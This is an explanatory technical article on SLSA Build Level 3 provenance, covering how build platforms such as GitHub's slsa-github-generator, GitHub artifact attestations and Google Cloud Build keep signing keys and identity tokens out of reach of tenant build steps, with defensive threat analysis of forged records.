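# Keeping provenance signing keys out of reach of build steps, from software builds to model training

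## Build provenance and what SLSA Build Level 3 demands of the signing key

Build provenance is a signed record of which platform built a piece of software, from what source code and with what settings. A person who downloads the software can compare the record with what they expected and reject the file if the two differ. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is the specification for these records, developed by industry consensus. Its build levels range from Level 0, which provides no guarantees, to Level 3.

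Much of Level 3 is about keeping the signing key secret. Something on the build platform must be able to sign the provenance record, and the same platform runs code that outsiders wrote. If that code can reach the key, the signature proves very little, because the code could have signed any record. The problem began with ordinary software and is harder with machine-learning models, where the "build" is a training run and the training code may have full control of the machine.

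The current version of the specification is v1.2. SLSA (2025) released its last draft for public review in November 2025. The main addition was a Source Track, a separate set of levels for how projects manage their source code. The build requirements did not change. SLSA's *Producing artifacts*, a page from an earlier version, uses the same wording for the Level 2 and Level 3 clauses.

### A small build and its record

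The maintainer of a small program, whose source code is in the git repository octocat/hello-world, wants to publish a release. If the maintainer compiled the program on a laptop and uploaded the result, users would have only the maintainer's word that the file matches the code. So the maintainer uses a hosted build service, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build. The service downloads the code, starts a clean virtual machine, runs the build commands there and collects one file, hello.tar.gz. It then writes a short record and signs it.

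The record contains the file's SHA-256 hash, the repository and branch that the maintainer requested (octocat/hello-world, main), the exact commit that the branch pointed to at the time, and an identifier for the service. The user's verification program checks the signature against a list of services that the user trusts, compares the downloaded file's hash with the one in the record, and compares the repository with the expected one. It should accept only certain pairs of signer and service. For example, it should accept a Google Cloud Build record signed by Google but reject the same record signed by GitHub.

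SLSA calls the maintainer a *tenant*, an untrusted user of the platform. The tenant defines the *build steps* (the commands that the platform runs) and picks the *external parameters* (here the repository and the branch). Even an honest maintainer counts as untrusted, because somebody else may have the maintainer's password and the rules have to hold for that person as well.

The *build platform* is all the hardware, software, people and organisations that a user must trust for the build to be faithful. A particular running installation of Tekton, an open-source build tool, is a build platform, but Tekton itself is not. Inside the platform, the *control plane* reads the external parameters, fetches the source, sets up a machine, starts the build steps on it and, from Level 2 upwards, produces the provenance. Administrators run the control plane, and tenants are not supposed to be able to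 control it.

The *build environment* is the machine on which the steps run, and the tenant may change anything there. If a build runs on several machines, the build environment includes all of them. An early version of SLSA gives the example of a build whose environment includes both a GitHub machine and a remote execution service. The *output digest* is the cryptographic hash of the finished file, and the provenance format records it in the "subject" field.

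Level 3 provenance has to list every external parameter, which is a literal value that the tenant typed in, such as a branch name. The list of dependencies, which are artifacts that the platform fetched, such as the commit behind that branch name, need only be a best effort. If a build script downloads a second script, the provenance may therefore not record it.

### What the attacker is after

Suppose a build with external parameters P would produce an artifact with hash X, and a build with parameters P′ would produce one with hash Y. In SLSA's description, the attacker wants a signed record that pairs P with Y.

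In this example, P is "build good/my-package", and X is the hash of the clean package it produces. P′ is "build evil/my-package", where evil/my-package is a copy of the good repository with a backdoor added by the attacker, and Y is the hash of the backdoored package. The attacker can start builds on the platform and upload files to the package registry, but cannot write to the good repository and has no insider access. Users' software accepts only packages whose record names good/my-package. Four records are conceivable.

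| Source in the record | Output in the record | How the record could arise | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| good/my-package (P) | X | An honest build of the good repository | Accepts, rightly |
| evil/my-package (P′) | Y | An honest build of the evil repository | Rejects: wrong repository |
| good/my-package (P) | Y | A forged record, or tampering with the good build | Accepts, wrongly |
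| evil/my-package (P′) | X | A build of the evil repository reports a hash it did not produce | Rejects: wrong repository |

The attacker benefits only if a package containing bad code comes with a provenance record that names the good repository. One way to achieve this is to tamper with the genuine build and leave its record alone. If a platform runs all of a project's builds on one machine under one Linux account, a malicious build can wait for the genuine one to start and swap its source files. A malicious build can also replace the `make` program on a machine that the platform later reuses. Alternatively, the attacker can build from a malicious repository and falsify the record afterwards, but then the attacker needs a signature for the false record.

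### Where Level 2 stops and Level 3 begins

At both Level 2 and Level 3, a hosted platform runs the build, and its control plane must generate and sign the provenance. The levels differ in how hard it is for a tenant to get around this. At Level 2 the platform must have some control against tampering by tenants, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. The control is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Forging provenance at this level takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. At Level 3, forgery should require a vulnerability that most adversaries can't exploit.

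Level 2 says that provenance *should* be signed with a private key that only the provenance-generating component can access. Level 3 changes "should" to "must", which removes the room for exceptions that "should" leaves in technical standards. Level 3 provenance must also include all external parameters, some of which Level 2 provenance may omit. Level 3 adds a requirement that builds be isolated from each other, even when they belong to the same project.

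SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), which describes an attack on packages in npm, the JavaScript package registry, explains that users trust each individual developer at Level 2 and the platform at Level 3. A developer who can influence a Level 2 pipeline can compromise the build. Level 2 is still worth having because an outsider who registers an impostor package cannot obtain a provenance record naming the genuine repository.

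The same account rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2 and describes Level 2 builders as producing provenance "within the build's own trust context". This seems to conflict with the v1.2 text, which already requires the control plane to generate the record at Level 2. Practice seems to be looser than the text, so it is probably safer to assume that the build steps could have reached whatever signed a Level 2 record.

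### The clauses on the signing key

Level 3's requirements for the key appear mainly under the heading "Provenance is Unforgeable". (The first draft used "Non-falsifiable", which SLSA's *Requirements* introduced as a stricter version of a Level 2 rule.) First, secret material that authenticates provenance, such as a signing key, must be stored in a secure management system, and only the build service account, under which the platform's own software runs, may have access to it. Second, the environment that runs the tenant's build steps must not have access to that material. Third, the control plane must generate or verify every field of the provenance, and the build steps must be unable to inject or alter anything. This third requirement refers to Level 2 for its exceptions, which are the names and digests of the output files and any fields that Level 2 does not require.

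The storage clause is needed even when the build environment cannot reach the key, because a key can be out of reach and still poorly protected, as it would be in a text file on an administrator's laptop. Secure storage is not enough either, since build steps that run under an account with access to the vault can reach the key inside it.

A further provision, under the heading "Isolated", forbids builds from accessing "any secrets of the build platform", such as the signing key. This is broader than protecting the material that authenticates provenance. The password the control plane uses to log in to its key store is arguably not such material, but a build that obtained it could use the key. The isolation provision clearly covers the password. The rest of that requirement deals with tampering: builds that overlap in time must not influence one another, each build must start in a fresh environment,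 no build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, and the platform must not open services that allow remote influence unless the provenance captures every such interaction as an external parameter.

### Three ways to forge a record

The crudest attack is to copy the key and sign false records elsewhere. SLSA gives the example of a platform that signs on the build worker, the machine where the tenant's steps run, so a malicious process on the worker can get the key. In another example, the control plane signs, but a build can break out of its container (the software partition around it) and reach the signing material. The storage clause, the ban on access from the build environment and the isolation provision all address this attack. It is the worst possibility for the platform because the attacker keeps the key after the build ends and can sign for any project whose records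 depend on that key.

Even if nobody can copy the key, build steps may be able to send a message to the program that holds it and get back a signature. The ban on access from the build environment almost certainly covers this case, because SLSA describes the corresponding threat as "use or exfiltrate" the signing key, so use alone is enough. The ban itself says only that the secret must not be "accessible" to that environment, which could be read narrowly to permit a key that signs freely but never leaves its store. Even on the narrow reading, the content clause would rule out the attack, because build steps that can get their own message signed have injected every field in it.

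An attacker can also supply false values without touching the key or the signer. This works when the control plane composes the record itself but takes some value from the build environment without checking it. If a worker under the attacker's control builds from evil/my-package but reports good/my-package as its source, and the control plane copies that into the record, a genuine signature covers a false statement. The content clause prevents this, while protecting the key does not. The remedy is simple for software builds because the control plane fetched the source, so it can record what it fetched and rely on the worker only for the output.

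The requirement to list every external parameter belongs with the content clause. If a setting changes the output but isn't recorded, an attacker can pass off Y as P even though every entry in the record is true. SLSA describes a platform that lets project owners debug a running build through a remote terminal (SSH). An attacker with an owner's account could use that access to alter the build partway through. Under Level 3, the provenance would have to list the access as an external parameter, and a verifier who did not expect it would reject the package.

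### Tokens, certificates and hardware

Instead of keeping a long-lived signing key, a platform can give a running build an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which workflow is running and from which repository. The token is usually in OpenID Connect format, hence "OIDC token". Whoever presents it to a suitable certificate authority receives a signing certificate in that workflow's name. Engineer in Tokyo, a software blog, traces this exchange for the open-source signing project Sigstore. The token therefore functions as a signing key, and a thief who holds it briefly can sign as the workflow. SLSA's 2026 account likewise counts a token within reach of the build steps as a breach of the rule on platform secrets. A *signing identity* is whatever lets its holder produce a signature that verifiers accept, whether a stored key or an identity token.

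The certificate that comes back binds a public key to the workflow's identity and soon expires. Nobody has to guard a private key for years, and a key that leaks after the certificate expires is of little use. *Verified Builds* describes how Sigstore also records the certificate in a public transparency log, which anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected. A project can search the log for signatures it did not make. SLSA recommends methods of this kind because they make key theft easier to detect and recover from. But a short-lived certificate does not protect against hostile code that is running inside the build when it signs. Such code needs only one signature, which users will continue to accept long after the certificate expires.

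A hardware security module is a device that holds a private key, signs with it internally and has no function for exporting it, which makes copying the key nearly impossible. SLSA mentions these modules among its sample answers to questions that users should ask a platform's operator, such as how the control plane keeps its secrets from build environments and how it protects them in memory. A module does not prevent forgery if build steps can send it requests, because it will sign a forged record as well as a genuine one. Protection then depends on which accounts and machines may call the module and which program composes the message.

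Under SLSA, the requirements for a tenant-supplied build machine depend on its role in generating provenance. If the platform generates the provenance and uses the machine only for individual tasks, the requirements don't apply to the machine. If the machine generates the provenance, it must meet all of them. If the platform gives the machine a credential for generating provenance, or if both contribute information to the provenance, both must meet the requirements. An identity token inside the build environment is such a credential.

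### Why the tenant may supply the output digest

Even at Level 3, the build steps may report the output digest, and the control plane need not check that they actually produced a file with that hash. SLSA gives the mitigation for a forged digest as "None; this is not a problem", even though the digest is half of what the attacker wants to see in the record.

A build gains nothing by falsely reporting the hash of a file, because it could have obtained the same record truthfully by downloading the file and outputting it unchanged. In the example, suppose a build from evil/my-package reports X, the hash of the clean package. The record then lists the evil repository beside X, and the verifier rejects it because the repository is wrong. The attacker needs a build from good/my-package to report Y, but does not control the steps of that build.

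This seems right as a comparison of what a build can do by lying with what it can do honestly, but it holds only if the build could have obtained the file, as a footnote in SLSA notes. Someone who knows only a hash cannot copy the file behind it, and finding another file that fits the hash would mean breaking the hash function. By falsely reporting that hash as its output, a tenant could still get a signed record of having built a file the tenant has never seen. According to SLSA, there is no known case in which this does damage, and it is hard to think of one for users who check the source repository. It would matter to somebody who took provenance as proof of possession, say in a dispute over who had a file first, but nobody designed provenance for that use.

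A more serious condition, which the argument leaves unstated, is that the digest must come from the build that the record describes. The copying argument compares what a build can report with what the same build can output. But a second build, or a stray process, might have access to the good build's reporting channel and not to its files. It could then send Y and get a record with P beside Y, which it could not have done by copying. The exception for the digest therefore depends on the rules that keep builds from influencing one another, and it creates a real vulnerability where those rules fail.

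The argument also doesn't settle how far the record can be trusted. It shows that a false digest adds nothing to what hostile code inside a build could already do, but such code could do a lot. If a compromised dependency runs in the build steps of good/my-package, it can replace the package with the backdoored one, and an uncompromised control plane will sign provenance linking P to Y. Level 3 provenance is evidence that a build started from P produced Y, but it doesn't establish that the source at P, compiled as written, yields Y. Checking that would require someone to repeat the build independently and get the same file bit for bit, which SLSA permits as one way of meeting its requirements but does not demand.

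### What Level 3 leaves out

The guarantee does not protect against the platform's own administrators. They can run code on the platform, log in to build environments and access the control plane's secrets, so a malicious administrator can forge any record. SLSA leaves verifiers to decide which platforms to trust, and suggests asking operators roughly how many employees have privileged access and whether using it requires a second person's approval. Level 4 of the first draft, described in SLSA's *Requirements*, was stricter. It allowed only a small number of administrators to override the guarantees, and each override required a second administrator's consent. In version 1.2 the build levels stop at Level 3, and a separate track on platform operations is only tentatively planned. This gap matters most when one organisation is both tenant and platform, because the people with a motive to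 falsify a record may be close colleagues of those who control the key.

Level 3 also doesn't cover builds that are risky by design. It is meant to ensure that a well-intentioned build runs securely, and it places no requirements on the build itself. A project can download unreviewed scripts partway through its build, or pass work to machines outside the platform, and still have Level 3 provenance. Level 3 doesn't cover malicious source code either. If someone with commit access to good/my-package adds a backdoor, the platform will build it and sign an accurate record of the build.

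## How GitHub's reusable-workflow generator keeps signing away from the build

GitHub Actions runs commands from a workflow file in a project's repository. The tenant writes the whole file, so the tenant would control any signing step placed there. The SLSA project's slsa-github-generator avoids this by putting the signing in a separate workflow, which the tenant can call but cannot edit.

The tool's *Technical Design* assumes that a project's maintainers may be malicious, and it rules out a stored signing key. GitHub can store encrypted secrets for a repository, but every maintainer with push access can get at them, regardless of branch protection rules. A malicious maintainer could therefore use a key stored there to forge provenance.

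### Jobs and reusable workflows

A workflow consists of one or more jobs, and on GitHub's own machines each job gets a fresh virtual machine. The design relies on this boundary by building the package in one job and signing the provenance in another. Separate machines are not enough by themselves, because a tenant's workflow file can set environment variables, shell defaults and background services that carry over into its jobs. A tenant might use these to change what the signing program does.

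A reusable workflow blocks that route. Another workflow calls it by name, but GitHub does not pass the caller's variables, defaults or services into it. The caller can set only the inputs that the reusable workflow declares. In SLSA's generator for container images, the source code puts the inputs that identify the image into environment variables whose names begin with "UNTRUSTED", and the signing script reads them from there. If the code pasted these inputs into the script's text instead, shell commands in a supplied "digest" could run.

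### One run, in order

SLSA (2022) released the generic generator for projects in any programming language, and the Python library urllib3 was among the early projects to use it. Suppose the maintainers of good/my-package use the generator for a release.

1. GitHub starts the build job on a fresh machine. The tenant's commands compile the package there and compute its SHA-256 hash.
2. The build job passes the hash to the reusable workflow as an input. The signing machine does not need the package itself.
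3. GitHub starts the generator's job on another fresh machine. This job has the permission `id-token: write`, so GitHub gives it a credential that it can exchange for an identity token.
4. The generator creates a key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and returns a certificate that is valid for ten minutes.
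5. The generator writes the provenance from data that GitHub supplies about the run, adds the reported hash, and signs the result.
6. The signature goes into Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and the tenant receives the signed provenance to publish beside the package. The private key never leaves the signing process and disappears with it.

Jobs can exchange files through GitHub's artifact storage, but any job in the workflow can upload there, so a compromised test job might replace the package. The hash in step 2 is instead passed as a short text value, which GitHub sends separately and labels with the job that produced it. If another job tampers with the package, the package will no longer match the hash. The exception that lets tenants supply the output digest depends on a safeguard of this kind.

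### The claim that names the signer

An identity token contains claims, which are facts about the running job that GitHub fills in and signs. For the release of good/my-package, the generator's token would include these three:

```
"repository":       "good/my-package"
"ref":              "refs/tags/v1.0.0"
"job_workflow_ref": "slsa-framework/slsa-github-generator/.github/workflows/generator_generic_slsa3.yml@refs/tags/v2.1.0"
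```

The `repository` claim identifies the caller, and the `job_workflow_ref` claim identifies the file that defines the running job, which here is the generator's workflow file. If a job defined in the tenant's own workflow file requested a token, `job_workflow_ref` would identify the tenant's file instead.

Fulcio copies the claims into the certificate. Ian Lewis, one of the generator's developers, shows a sample certificate in *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*. Its subject name is the workflow path, and other fields hold the repository, commit, branch, trigger and type of machine.

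A user's verification program, such as SLSA's slsa-verifier, gets the certificate from Rekor or from a file that comes with the provenance. It checks the provenance signature against the certificate, and the certificate against Fulcio's root certificate. It then checks that the certificate's workflow path matches a generator workflow it trusts. Finally, it checks the package's hash and source repository, and the release tag if the user requires a particular one. Without the workflow check, the program could accept provenance signed by a tenant's build job, because Fulcio issues certificates to any GitHub job that has a token.

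The workflow path ends in a version tag, which is a weakness. GitHub advises projects to refer to other people's workflows by commit hash, which nobody can redirect to different code. But slsa-verifier could not check references by hash, so SLSA instructed projects in the generator's README to use a full version tag such as v2.1.0. Users must therefore trust that nobody with control of the generator's repository has moved the tag.

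### Generators and builders

The generic generator signs provenance for a package that the tenant has already built, and SLSA calls such tools *generators*. SLSA also has *builders*, for example for Go and Node.js, whose reusable workflows run the build too. A builder still compiles on one machine and signs on another, so code that runs during the build cannot reach the key. SLSA recommends a builder if one exists for the package's language, and a generator if the release scripts are too complicated for a builder.

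A generator's record proves that a particular workflow in good/my-package ran at a particular commit and reported this hash, but it proves little about how the package was built. According to SLSA's 2022 README, generators cannot report the commands that produced an artifact, so a reader has to look for them in the repository. A builder's record also proves that a known workflow built that commit with the listed inputs on one of GitHub's machines.

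Generators can miss some of a build's inputs. Level 3 provenance must list every external parameter, and a GitHub workflow can receive parameters in several ways. Laurent Simon, another of the developers, warned in the 2024 discussion *[feature] Comparison to new GitHub Artifact Attestations?* that a maintainer could hide malicious instructions in an unrecorded input and have the build script execute them. At the time, the generators did not record repository variables, settings that maintainers store on GitHub outside the source code. Version 2.1.0 began recording them in February 2025, according to the release notes in Mend Renovate's *chore(deps): update slsa-framework/slsa-github-generator action to v2.1.0* (2025). Secrets are still unrecorded, since a public record cannot include them. Builders mostly avoid the problem because the build receives only what the caller passes through declared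 inputs.

Simon also noted that a project using a generator might build on its own machines or misuse caches. The certificate would not reveal this, because its machine-type field describes the signing job. According to SLSA's README, generators help projects meet Level 3's isolation requirement, but this seems true only of the signer. Whether one build could influence another depends on the project's own workflow, which slsa-verifier does not inspect.

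### An attacker with root in the build job

Suppose a library used by good/my-package contains malicious code that gains root on the build machine while the package compiles. The project uses the generic generator, and its workflow does not give the build job permission to request tokens or write to the repository.

| Item | Where it comes from | Can the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The package | Build machine | Yes |
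| Output digest | Build job's report | Yes |
| Source repository and commit | GitHub, through the signing job's token | No |
| Calling workflow | GitHub's data about the run | No |
| Recorded inputs | GitHub's data about the run | No |
| Builder identity | The `job_workflow_ref` claim | No |

The attacker can therefore swap in a backdoored package, report its hash and get a valid record naming good/my-package. Level 3 does not prevent this. Because the generator accepts a list of hashes, the attacker can also report the hashes of both the clean package and the backdoored one. The project would then publish the clean package as usual, while the attacker distributed the backdoored one elsewhere with valid provenance.

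However, the attacker cannot sign in the name of another project, claim a different commit or release, or falsify the inputs that the generator records. The attacker also cannot keep signing after the build job ends. Because both hashes appear in one signed record, an investigator who finds the backdoored package can trace it to the run and the commit that produced it.

If the workflow let the build job request tokens, code running as root could obtain a token and then a certificate. But the `job_workflow_ref` claim would name the tenant's own workflow file, so a verifier that expected the generator would reject the signature. This offers some protection when a tenant grants too many permissions, provided that verifiers check the claim.

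Using a builder would make the build job harder for an attacker to compromise, because the tenant's other jobs and scripts would not run there. But if the build tool executes code from libraries, as many do, the attacker could still use the malicious library to replace the package and its hash.

### Whether one job can build and sign at Level 3

GitHub introduced its own provenance feature, artifact attestations, in 2024. A project adds one step to its build job, and that step requests a token, gets a certificate from Sigstore and signs the provenance. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* rates this at Level 2 by itself and describes reusable workflows as a way to reach Level 3.

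GitHub has published two versions of that advice. GitHub's Level 3 guide tells projects to move their build steps into a reusable workflow and to generate the attestation there too. It does not require separate jobs. A post on GitHub's blog instead leaves the build where it is and moves only the signing, to a reusable workflow that receives a file name and a digest. According to the post, what distinguishes Level 3 is that signing is separate from the rest of the build job. (The post's sample code declares an input for a file path but then reads a name and a digest, so it needs correcting before use.)

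Some developers have read the advice as allowing building and signing in a single job. Attested Delivery's *SLSA Build Level 3 Is Nearly Free* presents a reusable workflow in which one job builds a container image and then signs its provenance on the same machine. songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions上で証明書を付与するサプライチェーン構築*, does the same for a Go program and also calls the result Level 3.

Under this arrangement, a caller cannot add a step that reads the token, and an organisation can review one shared workflow instead of hundreds of separate ones. GitHub's 2024 documentation recommended auditing the shared workflows against the Level 3 requirements. The shared job contains no "user-defined build steps" if that term means only the steps that callers write.

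That reading is hard to defend because the reviewed commands execute files that the reviewer never saw. `make` runs commands from the tenant's Makefile, `docker build` runs those in the tenant's Dockerfile, and package managers may run scripts from any library they install. In Attested Delivery's example, the job that runs `docker build` on the caller's repository also has permission to request a token. Docker at least runs the tenant's instructions in a container, while `make` would run them without isolating them from the rest of the job.

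Lewis explains that in an ordinary workflow, GitHub's action reaches only Level 2 by itself because it runs on the same virtual machine as the other build steps, which might read the certificate's private key. For Level 3, Lewis recommends reusable workflows because their jobs run on separate machines from the main workflow. This separates the signer from the caller's jobs, but if the reusable workflow builds and signs in the same job, its build steps might still read the key.

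According to Mark Mishaev's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a platform is not at Level 3 if a fully compromised build job can still sign a trusted attestation. Mishaev is a director of engineering at GitLab, a GitHub competitor, and this test favours GitLab because its back end writes and signs provenance after the build job has finished. But it is also a fair restatement of the rule that the build environment must not have access to the signing material, and a job that both builds and signs does not pass the test.

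A reusable workflow that builds and signs in one job therefore does not meet Level 3 if any of the tenant's code runs in that job, so the common claim is too strong. songmu's example is less exposed than most, because compiling a Go program does not ordinarily run the program's own code. But a harmless build in one project would not establish Level 3. When a user asked in the same 2024 discussion whether a project without workflow parameters could count GitHub's attestations as Level 3, Simon said no. The level applies to the builder, so that verifiers can trust it across all their dependencies without reading each project's workflow.

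The remedy is to split the reusable workflow into two jobs. The first builds the package without permission to request tokens and passes the digest to the second, which signs. The project's builders already do this, and it is compatible with GitHub's guide.

The security lost by using a single job depends on what verifiers check. GitHub and Fulcio fill in the certificate's fields, so hostile code that holds the private key still cannot change the repository or workflow named in the certificate. GitHub's verifier relies on those fields rather than on the provenance text that the build job signed. Lewis reports that some people call this combination "SLSA Build L2+". The two arrangements protect a user who checks only the repository and workflow about equally, because an attacker with root in the build job can get a backdoored package accepted under either.

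In a single job, the attacker can falsify anything the certificate does not contain, such as the workflow's inputs, which Simon considers necessary for investigating an incident. The attacker can also copy the key and sign on another machine for up to ten minutes, which leaves less evidence. The attacker may also obtain an identity token that other services accept, as happened in the TanStack attack of May 2026.

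According to SLSA's 2026 account, GitHub's path to Level 3 shifts trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. This is an improvement if a small security team keeps the workflow in a separate repository. Attested Delivery and songmu both keep it in the same repository as the calling workflow, so anyone who can change one can probably change the other. Attested Delivery says the caller cannot modify the workflow, but in this setup that is true only of a running job, not of a maintainer.

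Attested Delivery's verification command also checks only the repository. An attestation from any other workflow in that repository would pass, including one that signs in an ordinary build job. The `--signer-workflow` option in GitHub's command-line tool requires the attestation to come from a specific workflow file. songmu uses it with options that fix the commits of both the source and the workflow. If the shared workflow is in another repository, a user can instead name that repository with `--signer-repo`, but this accepts every workflow in it.

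### What users have to trust

Even with two jobs, the guarantee rests on several parties. The *Technical Design* lists what each must do:

- GitHub must run the code that the workflow file defines, keep jobs isolated from one another, pass hashes between them unaltered, keep the caller's settings out of the reusable workflow, and issue truthful identity tokens.
- Sigstore must check each token properly before it issues a certificate, and its signing keys must be short-lived.
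- The generator must write correct provenance and keep the build away from the key. The verifier must check signatures and contents correctly.

GitHub has by far the most power in this design. If it issued a false token, Fulcio could not detect it, and an attacker could sign as any project on GitHub. Signatures from public repositories are at least recorded in Sigstore's public log. For artifact attestations from private repositories, GitHub also runs the Sigstore instance, which has no transparency log. Customers of a company that builds in private repositories must therefore rely on GitHub for both the identity and the certificate, and they have no public list of signatures to search.

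The design also assumes that the signing job runs on a machine hosted by GitHub. If a project supplied the machine, its owner could change the code that the signing job runs, and the token would still name the trusted workflow. The generator's own jobs therefore request GitHub-hosted machines, although the tenant's build job may run elsewhere.

### Upkeep in late 2026

slsa-github-generator receives little maintenance, though its developers have not abandoned it. OpenSSF (2026), the foundation that hosts SLSA, counted one commit and activity on six issues in the 90 days before 21 April 2026. Its automated assessment gave the project 5 out of 10 for maintenance. API Evangelist's *SLSA GitHub Generator*, a catalogue entry, lists a commit from 7 August. Version 2.1.0, from February 2025, appears to be the latest release.

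The verifier may be the more pressing concern. Chainguard's *CGA-phv6-2vxp-rc55* lists a medium-severity 2026 vulnerability in a Sigstore component that slsa-verifier includes. Chainguard, which distributes its own package of the verifier, tried to update the component, but the build failed, and the company was waiting for the project to release a fix.

GitHub maintains its own action more actively. New projects should use `actions/attest`, now at version 4. The older `attest-build-provenance` is now a thin wrapper around it, according to the release notes in GitHub's *chore(deps): bump actions/attest-build-provenance from 3 to 4* (2026). GitHub updated *actions/attest* (2024) as recently as October 2026. Since July, the action has been able to use a list of output files that earlier steps declared, so the tenant doesn't have to name them again.

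The default example for `actions/attest` still runs `make` and signs in the same job, which is the Level 2 arrangement. But the action also accepts a digest in place of a file, so a project can call it from a separate signing job in a reusable workflow and get the generator's isolation without depending on the generator's code.

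## How Google Cloud Build signs with a key the platform holds

On Google Cloud Build, Google's hosted build service, Google signs the provenance after the build with a private key in one of its own cloud projects. Tenants do not configure a signing step, so they cannot put the build and the signer on the same machine by mistake, which is easy to do on GitHub. But users have to trust a long-lived key that only Google controls.

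### One build, in order

Suppose the maintainers of good/my-package publish it as a container image. They add a `cloudbuild.yaml` file to the repository. The file lists the build steps, names the image under `images`, and sets `requestedVerifyOption` to `VERIFIED`, so that the build succeeds only if Cloud Build generates provenance. They also create a trigger that starts a build whenever somebody pushes to the main branch.

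1. Cloud Build reads the configuration and starts a new virtual machine, called a worker. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Cloud Build*, each build gets its own machine, which the service destroys afterwards.
2. The worker fetches the source code and runs the steps one after another. Each step has its own Docker container, and all of them share the directory `/workspace`.
3. Once every step has succeeded, Cloud Build uploads the image to Artifact Registry, Google's package store. It saves the uploaded image's digest in its results for the build, as Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes.
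4. Google writes the provenance and signs it with a key in Cloud Key Management Service (Cloud KMS), which holds private keys and signs on request.
5. Google stores the signed record in the tenant's project, as metadata linked to the image.

Cloud Build can't generate provenance for an image that a build step uploads with `docker push`, according to Google Cloud's *Generate and validate build provenance*. The service has to upload the image itself, probably because it can't otherwise determine what the step uploaded.

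The worker would be a poor place for the signing key because build steps use its Docker daemon, the background program that runs containers. Control of a Docker daemon usually gives root access to the machine, so a hostile step can probably take over the worker and swap the image before the upload. A build can still meet Level 3 if a step can swap the image, but not if a step can reach the key.

### What the record contains

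Google publishes a sample record from a build on 1 August 2023. The build took 13 seconds, and the record's creation time is four seconds after the build finished, which is consistent with the service signing after the build steps end.

| Field | Value in the sample | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| `builder.id` | `cloudbuild.googleapis.com/GoogleHostedWorker`, written as an https address | Google |
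| `buildConfigSource` (external) | `cloudbuild.yaml` on `refs/heads/main` of `my-username/my-git-repo` | Tenant |
| `substitutions` (external) | Empty | Tenant, when starting the build |
| `systemSubstitutions` (internal) | Build number, commit, branch and trigger name, among others | Google |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit `525c52c…` and the digest of the Docker image that ran the step | Google |
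| `subject` | Image name and digest `7e9b6e7b…` | Build steps, through the image they produce |
| `keyid` | Version 1 of the key `google-hosted-worker` in the project `verified-builder` | Google |

Google keeps the tenant's values apart from its own. If a tenant overrides a default value such as the branch name, Google Cloud lists the new value under the external parameters. If someone submits a build by hand with its configuration inline, the record contains the steps and options themselves, because there is no repository file to point to.

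The same sample shows a `slsa_build_level` of 0 for the image, although Google claims Level 3. Google does not explain the value, but the program that calculates it may not yet have recognised the SLSA v1.0 provenance format, since the sample build ran 17 days before Google announced a preview of provenance in that format. The number appears in a summary of the image, outside the signed statement, so a verifier should rely on the signature and the builder ID instead.

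Since May 2026, build steps have also been able to add their own statements. A step writes a value to a results file, and Cloud Build attaches it to the build's results in an attestation. Google Cloud's *Build configuration file schema* gives an example meant to let users verify that a build fetched code only from github.com and gitlab.com, but the example's script just writes those two names to the file without checking anything. Google Cloud's *Verify image provenance* uses the same mechanism to record the base image of a custom operating-system image. Users should treat such results as claims by the tenant's build steps, regardless of how they are signed.

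### How a user checks the record

The user downloads the provenance with Google's command-line tool, which requires a Google Cloud login and access to the image's metadata. The user then gives slsa-verifier the provenance file, the image's name with its digest, and the expected source repository and builder ID. The name must include the digest because somebody could move a tag such as `latest` to another image after the check.

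According to pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for Go packages, slsa-verifier checks the signature, the builder, the source repository and some unsigned metadata that Google returns with the record. The repository check is essential because Google uses the same key for different customers, so an attacker who builds evil/my-package on Cloud Build also gets a valid Google signature. On Cloud Build, only the contents of the record identify the tenant's source, whereas on GitHub the certificate names the repository and workflow.

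The verifier needs Google's public key to check the signature. pkg.go.dev's *keys* (2023) describes a version of slsa-verifier that included public keys its developers had downloaded, one for each Google region. The developers called this a temporary solution and told users how to download the keys again and compare them.

A user can also check the signature by hand with OpenSSL. Google's sample command downloads a key named `builtByGCB`, which is not the key in its sample record, so the user must substitute the name from the `keyid` field.

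### What Google claims

Google Cloud claims that Cloud Build's provenance meets Level 3 of SLSA versions 0.1 and 1.0. It does not mention v1.2, which left the build requirements unchanged. Support for the v1.0 format became generally available for triggered builds in June 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Build release notes*.

Google claims SLSA Level 3 most explicitly for container images, and also claims it for npm packages in its release notes. Google says Cloud Build generates SLSA provenance for standalone Go, Maven and Python packages when it uploads them to Artifact Registry. Google does not rate each of these types separately, but its general Level 3 claim probably covers them. Its instructions for operating-system images also describe SLSA provenance without giving a level.

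Google makes the claim for Cloud Build without limiting it to one type of worker pool. Customers can use the default pool or a private pool, whose dedicated workers can reach the customer's internal network. Google hosts and manages both and documents a single expected builder ID, so checking only that ID probably does not reveal which pool ran the build.

A 2022 guest post on SLSA's blog explained the rating. Cloud Build already met the build requirements because it ran builds in isolated, temporary environments. It then met the provenance requirements by recording the configuration file and every parameter the user controlled. Neither reason concerns the signing key. The post says that users cannot tamper with the provenance, but it does not describe who or what may call the signing service.

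The key is in `verified-builder`, a project that belongs to Google rather than the tenant, which supports the claim. But outsiders cannot inspect Google's internal permissions, so they have to take Google's word that the worker holds no credential for requesting signatures.

### The service account is not the signer

Every Cloud Build step can act as the build's service account, a Google Cloud identity for software. Cloud Build connects the step's container to a local network named `cloudbuild`, from which programs can fetch the account's credentials. A step can use them to download private images, upload packages or deploy a program, depending on what the tenant allows. Commands in a Dockerfile run in a separate container, and Google Cloud tells tenants to add `--network=cloudbuild` if those commands also need the credentials.

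SLSA and Google use similar names for different accounts. SLSA reserves the signing key for the "build service account", the account that runs the platform's own software. Google's "Cloud Build service account" is the one that the tenant's steps can use. Anyone who applied SLSA's rule to Google's account would give those steps access to the signing key, which the rule forbids.

The service account has no role in the `verified-builder` project, and a tenant cannot give it one, because only Google can grant permissions there. An attacker who took over a build should therefore be unable to request a provenance signature, even if the build's service account had full control of the tenant's project. The attacker could still do a lot of other damage, such as deleting the stored record or uploading a backdoored image without provenance.

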